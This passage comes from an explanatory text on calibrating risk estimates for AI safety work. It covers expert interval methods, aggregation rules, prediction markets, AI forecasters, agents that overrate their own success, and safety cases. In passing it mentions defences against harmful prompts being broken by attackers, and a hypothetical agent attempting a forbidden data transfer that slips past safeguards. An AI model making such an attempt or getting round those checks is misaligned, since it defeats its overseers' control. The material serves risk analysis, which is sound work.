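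Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues tested a shorter procedure in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (2010). The expert gives a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, then says how likely the range is to contain the truth. Analysts can convert the answers to a common confidence level. For example, to turn a 60% range of 2 to 6 with a best guess of 4 into an 80% range, they might multiply each limit's distance from the best guess by 80/60, which gives about 1.3 to 6.7. If errors follow a normal curve, the right factor is about 1.5, so this conversion leaves the range too narrow.

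In three studies of the procedure with 79 experts in public health, epidemiology and ecology, the experts' 80% ranges contained the true value 68% of the time. That is much better than experts did in most earlier studies, but those studies used different people and questions. Two of the three studies compared the procedure with asking only for an 80% range and a best guess. They found a medium-sized advantage for the procedure of 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true advantage could be almost nothing.

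Letting experts choose their own confidence level may help because people find high levels especially hard. In a 2007 study by David Budescu and Ning Du, 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide.

### Looking for reasons to be wrong

A person can consider the opposite by writing down the strongest reasons their answer might be wrong before saying how confident they are. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested this in 1980 with two-choice questions. People who had to give a reason against their answer became better calibrated, but those who gave a reason in its favour did not. This supports the idea that people become overconfident because they mainly look for evidence that they are right.

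In 2017 Daniel Walters and colleagues had people list what they didn't know about a question. This reduced overconfidence more than asking them to consider the alternative did, and it left confidence unchanged on topics where people were already well calibrated or underconfident. For a safety claim, the list might include attacks nobody has tried and settings nobody has tested. The experiments used general-knowledge questions and measured confidence immediately, so they don't show whether the habit lasts or works for forecasts about AI. They also tested only the probabilities people gave to their chosen answers, not how wide a range people gave when estimating a number.

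Asking for the two limits of a range separately may also bring contrary evidence to mind, though less directly. Asking this way raised the hit rate in a study described earlier, but in the Pittsburgh experiment by Haran and colleagues, the hit rate was 74% whether people were asked for separate limits or a single range.

### Starting from similar cases

In reference-class forecasting, a person chooses a set of similar past cases, looks up how they turned out, and then adjusts for what is different this time. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the "outside view", in contrast to the "inside view", a forecast built from the details of the case.

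Jørgensen and colleagues gave 20 software professionals the specification of a finished project that had taken 2,400 hours, and all 20 estimates were too low. Software developers averaged 665 hours, project managers 996, and "engagement managers", who deal with clients and contracts, 1,487. Only two of the 90% ranges contained the actual figure, and both came from engagement managers. The developers had divided the work into detailed parts and probably left some out. The less technical staff may have taken the outside view, comparing the job with whole projects they remembered, and this possibly improved their estimates. With only one project, the differences between the groups could also be luck.

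Wider ranges alone would not have solved the problem. A 1990 NASA guideline suggests a range from half to double the estimate once the requirements are settled. Applying it to the 20 estimates would have raised the number of ranges containing 2,400 from two to eight. The other 12 estimates were so low that even doubling them would not have reached 2,400. Past cases can correct this kind of underestimation if they show how far similar projects typically overran.

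Adjusting an optimistic estimate using overruns on similar projects may not correct it enough. In 2004, planners expected a tram line in Edinburgh to cost £320 million. Consultants who looked at overruns on similar projects put the median cost at £357 million and gave an 80% chance that it would stay below £400 million. The line eventually cost about £628 million in 2004 prices, so the new median had corrected only about 12% of the error. This case alone doesn't discredit the method, because a calibrated forecaster should expect one project in five to exceed an 80% limit.

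Choosing the reference class is the hardest step for new technology. Suppose a team is 90% confident that its new defence against harmful prompts will survive a month of expert attacks. One possible class is the 12 published defences that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues examined and broke. A simple rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to this record of no successes in 12, which gives a starting estimate of 1/14, or about 7%. The team may have good reasons to go higher, for example if its attackers will have less time or skill than Nasr and Carlini had. But it should choose the class before looking at the failure rate. Otherwise, it can keep searching until it finds a class that supports the 90%.

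### Imagining that the plan has failed

A premortem applies the same search for contrary reasons to a whole plan. Before the work starts, the team imagines that the plan has failed. Each person privately writes down why, and the team collects the reasons and changes the plan. In a 2010 experiment by Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins, 178 people assessed a plan for a flu epidemic, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it more than alternatives such as listing pros and cons.

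Nobody carried out the plan, so it is unclear whether the lower confidence was more accurate or just more pessimistic. Participants in a premortem also imagine only failure, so a critic who expects a safeguard to fail should instead imagine that it has worked for a year and explain why. Premortems may be most useful for finding faults to fix, which a team can judge by counting the listed problems it had not already planned for.

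### Why clients may reward narrow ranges

Someone who has learned to give honest ranges may still prefer not to. One developer told Jørgensen and colleagues that managers would interpret a very wide range as "a total lack of competence". To test this, the researchers showed 37 software professionals the records of two imaginary developers on the same five tasks. Both had the same central estimates and claimed 90% confidence. One had given narrow ranges, three of which contained the actual effort, and the other had given wide ranges, four of which did.

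Of the 37 professionals, 35 preferred the developer with the narrow ranges, and 29 thought this developer knew more about the work. But 17 thought the developer with the wide ranges understood the uncertainty better, while only 11 thought the developer with the narrow ranges did. They apparently distinguished knowledge of the task from knowledge of its uncertainty, and preferred to hire for the first.

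The developer who gave wide ranges has the better interval score over the five tasks, 79 against 118.5 for the narrow ranges (lower is better). If both developers had called their ranges 50% ranges instead of 90% ones, the penalty for a miss would have been smaller and the narrow ranges would have scored better, 38.5 against 63. The clients' preference for narrow ranges is therefore reasonable for 50% ranges but not for 90% ones.

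In a second comparison, the two developers gave identical ranges with a 60% hit rate, but one claimed 90% confidence and the other 60%. The professionals split almost evenly, 15 to 14. Admitting to lower confidence seems to count against a developer less than giving a wider range. This is another reason for managers to set the limits themselves and ask developers how likely the outcome is to fall within them.

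### Which methods have the best evidence

The table ranks the methods by how well researchers have tested them on realistic judgements, not by the size of the effect.

| Method | Best evidence | What changed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Short course in probability | control groups over four years of tournaments | better calibration and discrimination | across the tournaments, with continued practice |
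| 2. Probability that a fixed range is right | random assignment in an experiment and on 70 real projects | confidence close to the hit rate; central estimates no better | not tested after a return to the old question |
| 3. Many questions with summary feedback | laboratory training over up to 11 sessions | better calibration | through the sessions, with limited carry-over |
| 4. Reasons against, or a list of unknowns | several laboratory experiments | less overconfidence in chosen answers | measured immediately |
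| 5. Probabilities for every bin | three favourable experiments and ten critical studies | wider ranges, but no less confidence in the best guess | carry-over not reproduced |
| 6. Four-step ranges | three studies of 79 experts | less overprecision, by an uncertain amount | not tested |
| 7. Cautious AI adviser | one experiment with 300 novices | less extreme probabilities | same session only |
| 8. Reference classes | part of the tournament course; little evidence on their own | can move the central estimate | unknown |
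| 9. Premortem | one experiment on confidence in a plan | lower confidence, with calibration untested | unknown |

The fixed-range question may be the best choice for a team that wants to start now, even though it ranks second. It needs no training, it worked in the setting most like an AI laboratory, and it corrected a larger error than the tournament forecasters' average overconfidence of three points.

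None of these methods has been shown to calibrate estimates of very rare events. A person who learns from feedback that their 90% should have been 75% has learned almost nothing about whether their one in 10,000 should be one in 1,000. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found limited carry-over even between similar tasks, which is a reason not to expect much carry-over to rare events. Using bins could make such estimates worse. If the risk of disaster is one in 10,000, someone who puts 1% in the "disaster" bin only because it is on the form overstates the risk a hundredfold, and someone who rounds it down to zero leaves it out of the estimate.

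Methods that need no feedback are easier to apply to AI safety work. A researcher can list reasons against a safety argument, or things nobody has checked, and use the list to estimate the chance that the argument is flawed. For an extreme warning, the researcher can list reasons the disaster might not happen. Even when there are no past disasters to count, researchers can use past cases to estimate parts of the problem, such as how often similar safeguards have failed under attack.

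Practice can improve estimates of some of the steps that lead to a rare event. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent will attempt a forbidden transfer of data this year, a 10% chance that the safeguards will miss the attempt, and a 5% chance that a missed attempt will cause severe harm. The overall risk is then 0.1%. If the team makes enough similar forecasts, it can check its first estimate against incident logs and its second against planted attempts. It gets almost no feedback on the third, and if that figure should be 50%, the overall risk is 1% even if the other two estimates are accurate.

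## Combining estimates: panels, prediction markets and AI forecasters

An organisation that doubts any one person's judgement can ask several people and combine their answers. This works when people make different mistakes, because an estimate that is too high offsets one that is too low. Averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone makes.

Suppose each member of a panel typically misses the true value by 10 percentage points. For a panel of n people,

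typical error of the average = individual error × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

where ρ is the correlation between members' errors: 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes the same one. With unrelated errors, the average of five people typically misses by 4.5 points and the average of 50 by 1.4. With a correlation of 0.5, five people miss by 7.7 points and 50 people by 7.1, which is no better than two people with unrelated errors. AI researchers read the same papers and test the same few models, so a large panel of them may contain much less independent judgement than its size suggests.

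In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals, which would lift a typical participant to about the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians beat a formula predicting no change, but they did not beat one that extended the current trend. Participants also underestimated AI progress as a group, and taking the median could not remove this shared error.

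### Which average to use

Suppose five researchers put the chance that a new agent will leak customer data within a year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. The combined figure depends on the rule:

| Rule | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Median | 5% |
| Mean | 9.6% |
| Average of the log-odds | 5.2% |
| Average of the log-odds, times 1.5 | 1.3% |

The five log-odds are −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −2.20 and −0.85. Their average is −2.90, which converts back to 5.2%.

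The rules respond differently to extreme answers. If the most optimistic researcher had said 0.001% instead of 1%, the median would still be 5% and the mean would barely move, but the log-odds average would fall to 1.4%. A single answer of 0% would reduce it to 0%. The mean reacts more to high answers. If the most pessimistic researcher had said 90% instead of 30%, the mean would rise to 21.6% and the log-odds average to 9.2%.

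The mean suits cases where people disagree because they have different pictures of how the system behaves, which is common in safety work. Someone who thinks exactly one of the five researchers has the right picture, but has no idea which, should put the risk at 9.6%. The median would discard most of the information in the 30% estimate, which may come from the one person who has found a flaw. Before choosing a rule, the organiser should ask the person who gave that estimate to explain it.

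The last row of the table shows extremizing, which pushes a combined probability away from 50% because people who hold different evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. Jonathan Baron, Barbara Mellers and colleagues gave this explanation in 2014 for why extremized averages fitted real outcomes better in forecasting tournaments. Suppose two analysts start from even odds and each finds a separate piece of evidence that favours a claim by four to one, so each says 80%. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the odds, get 16 to one and say 94%. But if both analysts had read the same report, the right answer would still be 80%.

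A factor of 1.5 lowers the five researchers' combined estimate from 5.2% to 1.3%. If all five relied on the same set of tests, they share one body of evidence, and the adjustment has cut the stated risk by three-quarters for no reason.

Even if the researchers had separate evidence, that would not necessarily justify the cut, because extremizing away from 50% treats 50% as the starting point. If about 5% of similar agents leak data, and the researchers started from that figure, an average of 5.2% means their new evidence roughly cancels out, leaving little to amplify. Extremizing makes an agent look safer whenever the combined risk estimate is below 50%, so a developer should use it only with a factor fitted to the same group's past forecasts on similar questions, and should also publish the estimate without it.

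### Panels that estimate before they talk

Discussion lets people share evidence, but it can also make their errors more alike, especially if a senior person speaks first. Structured panels therefore collect private estimates before anyone talks. In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a facilitator takes a varied group through four steps:

1. Each person studies the question alone and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate. For quantities, they also say how likely their range is to contain the truth.
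2. The facilitator shows everyone the answers without names. The group discusses why they differ, what evidence each person used and whether everyone understood the question in the same way. Nobody has to agree.
3. Each person privately gives a second set of estimates.
4. The facilitator combines the second set, usually with a simple average.

Victoria Hemming and colleagues tested the protocol in 2018 by randomly dividing 76 people into eight groups and asking them to forecast 14 physical and biological measurements on the Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers almost always beat those of individuals, and discussion improved both, partly by removing ambiguity in the questions.

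Results were more modest in a harder test, in which Alexandru Marcoci and colleagues used a protocol of this kind to judge 100 research claims from early papers about the COVID-19 pandemic, then ran new replications of 29 of them. After discussion, experienced participants correctly classified 61% of the claims and beginners 69%, a difference that chance could explain. The procedure gave people some ability to tell sound findings from unsound ones, but much less than most readers would expect of an expert panel.

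*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. The panel judged that several AI risks would still have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome after pragmatic precautions. A panel's answers can converge because members learned something or because they drifted towards the majority, and the final figures look the same in both cases. To tell which happened, an organiser needs to include some questions with known answers.

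### Weighting experts by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk analysis, published a method in 1991 that uses such questions. The organiser first gives each expert about ten test questions from the field whose answers the experts don't know but the organiser does or soon will. For each question, the expert states a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible values into four zones. If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall into those zones 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time over many questions.

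The accuracy score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, do at least as badly as the expert being scored. Suppose ten true values fall into one expert's four zones 1, 4, 5 and 0 times. That expert's score is about 0.68. A second expert gives narrower ranges, and the counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3. The second expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only four times in ten, and the score is about 0.002.

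Each expert also receives an information score, which is higher for more concentrated answers. An expert's weight is the accuracy score times the information score, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cut-off. One expert's information score is rarely more than a few times another's, while the two accuracy scores here differ by a factor of nearly 400, so the second expert could not make up the difference by giving more concentrated answers. The organiser then applies the weights to the questions of interest, whose answers nobody knows.

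The method has an unusually long record. Cooke and colleagues reported in 2021 on studies since 2006 in which 530 experts had answered 580 test questions from their own fields. Most of the experts were poorly calibrated. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, combining their full distributions improved point predictions by 46% with equal weights and by 65% with performance weights. Much of the gain therefore came from using the full distributions, which any panel can do without test questions.

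Critics have asked whether the weights improve estimates on questions that weren't used to set them. In 2008, Robert Clemen re-examined 14 earlier studies, leaving out each test question in turn, and found no consistent advantage over equal weights. Later analyses of more studies, including Cooke's own, found an advantage in most cases. Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe objected in 2015 that people who do well on the test questions may not do well on the real ones.

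With only ten questions, scores also depend heavily on luck. A perfectly calibrated expert's accuracy score is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so two equally good experts could score 0.9 and 0.1, and one would get nine times the weight of the other. An AI company could ask panelists to estimate the success rates of attacks in tests that it has run but not yet shown them. Their answers would help identify who is overprecise about attacks but, like short-run accuracy in the Persuasion Tournament, would give little guidance on whose estimate of a catastrophe to trust.

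### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people decide how much weight their own forecasts get by how much they bet. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the event has a 40% chance can expect to profit by buying at 30 cents, and the purchase pushes the price up. People with better information have a reason to trade more, and nobody has to decide in advance who the experts are.

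*The knowability of the future* found from about one million resolved contracts on four platforms that large public markets are well calibrated on average, even long before the outcome. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports systematic bias in some highly consequential areas. Many of the million contracts were also easy to forecast, so good calibration across all of them is weak evidence that a lightly traded market on a rare accident would be well calibrated.

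A prediction market's price can differ from its traders' average belief, a point that *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) attributes to a 2006 paper by the economist Charles Manski. Suppose each trader has $1 and spends all of it on the side they think is underpriced. At a price of 30 cents, each buyer can afford 3.3 contracts and each seller can back 1.4, so the two sides match only if 30% of traders are buyers. A 30-cent price therefore means that 30% of traders think the probability is above 30%, and the average belief could be anywhere from 9% to 51%. Real traders bet more cautiously, which usually keeps the price closer to the average.

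An AI laboratory could run an internal prediction market similar to those at other companies. In a 2015 paper, Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz studied such markets at Google, Ford and a basic materials conglomerate they call Firm X. Few people traded and the prizes were small, but the markets improved on the forecasts of the firms' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%. A 25% reduction makes the typical error about 13% smaller.

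The clearest fault was optimism at Google, where prediction market traders overpriced outcomes that would be good for the company. In earlier work with Justin Wolfers, Cowgill and Zitzewitz found that this optimism was stronger among new employees and after days when Google's share price rose. People who sat near each other also made similar trades, which suggests that their errors were not independent. The optimism shrank over time because experienced traders bet against it. An AI laboratory that hires quickly and pays its staff in shares that have been rising in value has the same conditions that accompanied optimism at Google.

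### Markets on whether studies will replicate

Anna Dreber and colleagues (2015) ran markets in which researchers bet on whether published psychology findings would replicate when other teams repeated the studies. If a price above 50 cents counts as a prediction of success, the markets correctly predicted the results for 71% of 41 findings. A survey of the same participants beforehand was correct for 58%. Predicting failure every time would have been correct for 61%, because only 39% of the findings replicated.

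The average price was 55%, so the traders overestimated the replication rate by 16 points. A later project on 18 economics experiments had a similar gap, with an average price of 75% and a replication rate of 61%. In a third project, on 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the average price was 63% and the replication rate was 62%. When Michael Gordon and colleagues pooled 103 findings from four such projects in 2021, the markets were right 73% of the time, but the surveys did almost as well. Betting therefore had a much smaller advantage over surveys than the first project suggested.

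AI laboratories could use either method to decide which safety results to repeat before relying on them. Traders in replication markets had an easier task than the researchers in Wen and colleagues' study, because they could see a finished study, including its sample size and the strength of its evidence.

### When few people trade or the price affects the decision

Markets work least well on unlikely harms, because the rewards for correcting a mistaken price are small. Company markets often use an automated trader, funded by the sponsor, that always offers to buy or sell. A common version, designed by the economist Robin Hanson, moves the price by a formula based on the log score. Suppose the sponsor sets up a small market where someone must stake about $230 to push the price of an accident from 10% down to 1%. If there is no accident, that person gets the stake back with a profit of about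 $10. If the true risk is 10%, that person's expected loss is only about $14.

An employee who wants a product to ship might gladly pay $14 to make the accident look ten times less likely. An honest colleague can expect to earn only the same $14 by pushing the price back up, and may have to wait a year for the money. A bigger subsidy raises the cost of manipulating the price and the reward for correcting it in proportion, so a company that wants a useful price on a rare event has to pay for a larger subsidy.

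Employees may also be able to influence the outcomes they bet on. Someone who bet on a security failure could profit by leaving a flaw unfixed. Trades based on confidential test results might also reveal those results through the market price. A company can bar the people directly responsible for an outcome from trading, but they often know the most about it.

A harder problem arises if the price affects the decision, because there may then be no correct price. Suppose a model carries a 10% risk of serious misuse if released, and the company promises to delay the release if the market price implies a risk above 5%. Any price above 5% is too high, because the company will delay the release and there will be no misuse. Any price of 5% or below is too low, because the company will release the model and the risk will be 10%.

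The usual answer is a conditional market on misuse *if the model is released*, which refunds every bet if it is not. But the price then depends on why the company would release the model. Suppose half of its candidate models carry a 1% risk and half a 20% risk, and the final checks will stop four out of five of the riskier ones. The average risk is 10.5% among all candidates but about 4.2% among those that pass the checks, so a well-informed conditional market would settle near 4.2%. A manager who took this as the risk of releasing now, before the checks, would underestimate it by more than half.

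*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the same confusion with elections. A party may be likely to win because the economy is already bad, so a bad economy after its victory does not show that voting for it caused the damage. A company could avoid this problem by deciding a small share of cases at random and paying out bets only on those, but it could not reasonably decide at random whether to release a dangerous model. It could randomise smaller choices, such as which user accounts get a new filter first.

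### AI forecasters

AI systems can now search for news, reason about a question and state a probability at little cost. The best perform about as well as top human forecasters on standard questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. Half the questions in each round come from data series such as share prices, and half from prediction platforms. On the platform questions, a system from the company Cassi AI became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median.

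The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, whereas they normally work in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasting services, but the institute also acknowledges that the human data is old and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

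Metaculus avoids the problem by having people and AI systems, or "bots", answer the same questions in the same season. It compares the combined forecast of ten professional forecasters with that of the ten best bots, on a scale where zero means equal accuracy and negative scores mean the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus reports that they scored −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026, with a confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives −0.26 for the following season, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

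The limits of averaging are even clearer with bots than with people. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weaker bots beyond the first ten made the combined forecast worse. In summer, a team of the top ten bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A simple average gives a poor forecaster the same weight as a good one, so weak bots that share a mistake can pull the average away from the strong bots' forecasts.

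AI forecasts may also overlap heavily with the human forecasts they appear to confirm. ForecastBench shows participants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than this price, and that none demonstrably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, the benchmark's own models scored 51.5 when they weren't shown the price and 68.1 when they were. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to beating the price convincingly.

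Superforecasters saw the prices too, so this does not overturn the finding that the best AI systems forecast about as well as they do. But it matters when an organisation combines forecasts. If an AI forecasts 36% mainly because the market price implies 36%, averaging the two adds almost no information, and extremizing the average would count the market's evidence twice.

### An automated estimate of catastrophic risk

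The Forecasting Research Institute has used AI forecasters on questions that nobody can score in time. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook, launched in September 2026, takes the median of four leading models. Every week, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model does its own web research and submits probabilities with a short explanation. These were the first results for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, beside the expert panel's medians for a similar question, given earlier:

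| By the end of | Median of four AI models | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The four models' individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, a narrower spread than people usually show on this subject. But the models come from two companies, were trained on much of the same text and can access the same web pages, including the expert panel's published forecasts, so their agreement is weak evidence that 6% is about right.

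The models also put the risk within the next 12 months at 0.01%. To reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the yearly risk over the remaining period must average about 14 times as much. Checking whether the models' explanations justify such a steep rise is more useful than comparing the headline figure with one's own opinion. The dashboard can also show how the estimates respond to news, but it cannot show that they are calibrated. Success on ForecastBench is only indirect support for that, because most of its questions are about much more ordinary events.

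### Rare, conditional and fast-growing outcomes

Researchers can use simulated worlds to test rare and conditional forecasts directly. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) paused a computer game or disease model, described its state to 24 AI models and asked what would happen next. They then ran the simulation about 1,000 times from the same point to estimate the true probabilities.

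Every model overestimated the probability of rare events in a city-building game. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. Lee and colleagues selected these questions because the true probability was 5% or less, so even a sensible forecaster who could not tell which events were rare would overestimate them on average. This selection explains part of the error, but probably not average forecasts as high as 30%. More capable models overestimated less. The test mostly used the models' lowest reasoning settings, so it may understate how well they forecast with more time to reason.

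To test models on conditional questions, Lee and colleagues asked them for forecasts about a strategy game, revealed one true fact about the future and asked for new forecasts. When the fact should have shifted the probability by more than five points, the models revised their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they revised them by the wrong amount, and on average the new forecasts were no more accurate than the first ones. Alexander reports that people at the Forecasting Research Institute still think AI is worse than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

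The risk dashboard also estimates how the danger changes if AI improves quickly. With progress set at each model's own 75th percentile, the combined estimate of catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high. The strategy game test suggests that the direction of this change is more reliable than its size.

AI forecasts of fast growth are unreliable and can be too high or too low. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable models gave worse long-range forecasts of quantities that grow ever faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. The models extended the growth too far, which raised the top of their ranges. Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might end Brazil's hyperinflation, but still followed the trend and gave a central estimate about seven million times too high. In the strategy game used by Lee and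 colleagues, however, growth continued and the models' ranges were too low. At the longest horizon, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentile 56% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from well-calibrated forecasts.

Merrill and colleagues also showed that yes-or-no questions can hide the problem. A model can answer well when asked whether a value will be above today's, even if the upper limit of its forecast range is absurd. Most forecasting benchmarks use only yes-or-no questions, so a laboratory that wants AI forecasts of compute use or attack volumes should test the models on full ranges.

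AI forecasters also do poorly at predicting research progress. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances. The models were close to chance at predicting whether an advance would happen, and each one, on average, expected advances later than they came. GPT-5.4, the newest, predicted them an average of 9.5 months too late. Human forecasters have made the same error about AI. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year, and it solved one in September. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would still have given 5%.

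### AI agents that predict their own success

Developers increasingly ask AI agents whether their own work is correct, and the answers have been much less reliable than AI forecasts of world events. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult software tasks. A second copy of each model then reviewed the proposed solution and estimated the chance that it was right:

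| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An agent that estimated a 77% chance of success every time and succeeded 22% of the time would have a Brier score of 0.47, compared with 0.17 if it had estimated 22% every time. The estimates also did little to distinguish good solutions from bad ones. Given one success and one failure, the reviewers assigned the success a higher probability 51% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%.

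Asking several models did not solve the problem. When models from three companies estimated their chances before starting, all three predicted the same outcome, success or failure, on 87% of the tasks. Only 13% of these shared predictions were correct, so agreement between the models was a poor reason to trust a prediction.

Kaddour and colleagues reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points by telling the reviewer to look for bugs before giving a probability. People also become better calibrated when they list reasons against their answer. For GPT-5.2-Codex, confidence fell about equally on good and bad solutions, so a statistical correction based on past results would have worked better and used less computation. For the other two models, confidence fell more on bad solutions, which suggests that the search found real faults, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

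These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may judge their work better. A team can test this by recording an agent's stated confidence on tasks that people or automatic tests then check. If the agent succeeds at 22 of 100 such tasks, the team could estimate its success rate on similar work at about 15% to 31%, regardless of its stated confidence.

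## Having outsiders and opponents test the claim

Averaging several people's estimates leaves their shared mistakes in place, and colleagues at one company share tests, internal information and an interest in releasing the model. People outside the company, and people who expect a claim to be false, have more reason to look for those mistakes. But they can only attack written reasoning, so the company first has to set out its argument in full.

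### How a safety case works

Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aviation write safety cases that critics can test. A safety case begins with a top claim about the system and divides it into smaller claims, each supported by evidence such as test results. Critics then look for defeaters, reasons that would undermine a step in the argument if true.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines an argument of this kind about hacking. The top claim and sub-claims in the table below come from the paper's example, and the other rows are illustrations.

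| Part of the safety case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk |
| First sub-claim | The system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards |
| Second sub-claim | The system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack |
| Evidence | In a trial, novices who used the system did no better at test attacks than novices who did not |
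| Defeater | Skilled attackers may gain from the system even if novices don't |
| Remaining doubt | Attackers may build better tools around the system than the testers had |

The developer can answer this defeater by repeating the trial with skilled attackers. If the system helps them, the developer has to add safeguards, withhold the system or make a weaker claim. Doubts that the developer can neither confirm nor rule out stay in the safety case, so that whoever approves the release knows about them.

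The example is an "inability" argument, which holds that the system can't cause the harm. If a system could cause the harm, the developer has to argue that safeguards would prevent it or that the system would not attempt it. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol "High" for cybersecurity in July 2026, so it would be hard to argue inability for a model like that.

Developers also choose how strong a claim to make. Few arguments could support a claim of "no risk". Barrett and colleagues contrast it with a claim that the chance of damage above a stated amount is no more than a stated percentage. The second claim is easier to support and to score later. It also makes clear that the chance of harm stated in the claim is different from the chance that the argument for the claim is sound. A reader needs both probabilities for the flawed-argument formula described earlier.

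### How certain each part has to be

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. They took a small part of the safety case, with seven components that all had to hold, and combined the components' probabilities in two ways. One method multiplies them, which assumes that the components are independent. The other adds up the doubts, so seven components with 1% doubt each leave 7% doubt overall. This gives the lowest confidence consistent with the seven figures, however the components depend on each other.

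| Confidence in each of seven components | Overall, by multiplying | Overall, by adding doubts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 48% | 30% |
| 95% | 70% | 65% |
| 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 99.3% | 95% | 95% |

Reaching 95% confidence overall takes about 99.3% confidence in every component. A full safety case has many more components, and with 70, each would need about 99.93%.

People can rarely justify figures like these, as the early experiments with 98% ranges showed. A team would also need hundreds of scored judgements to learn whether its 99.3% should have been 98%. The difference matters because seven components at 98% each give only 87% overall.

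The top claim may be true even if the argument for it fails, so low confidence in the argument does not mean that the system is probably dangerous. Barrett and colleagues also point out that their result applies to arguments in which every part must hold. A second, independent argument for the same claim would raise overall confidence, as in the earlier collider example.

To estimate the separate probabilities, Barrett and colleagues used a Delphi panel, the method of repeated estimates described earlier, with language models playing all the experts. They worried that outsiders would distrust a developer's subjective figures. Anyone can rerun such a panel and read the reasoning behind each figure, which is difficult with human experts. But a figure can be wrong even if a rerun reproduces it, and the experiment by Kaddour and colleagues showed that it can also be wrong when models agree on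 it.

In 2017, two NASA researchers, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway, reviewed proposed methods for combining the figures. They found that the methods could give implausible results, and they found little evidence that any of them worked in practice. Barrett and colleagues conclude that credible numbers are hard to obtain but that trying to produce them can improve the safety case.

Rough numbers are more useful for deciding which defeater to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues consider how likely a defeater is to be right, how much damage it would do to the argument and how much work it would take to settle. Suppose one defeater has a 30% chance of being right, would lower confidence in the top claim by 20 points and would take two weeks to investigate. The expected drop in confidence is 6 points, or 3 points per week of work. Another has a 5% chance of being right, would lower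 confidence by 60 points and would take six weeks, which comes to half a point per week. The team should start with the first, and that order would stay the same despite fairly large errors in the estimates.

### The objection from confirmation bias

A person whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson made this objection to safety cases in 2011 and argued that engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

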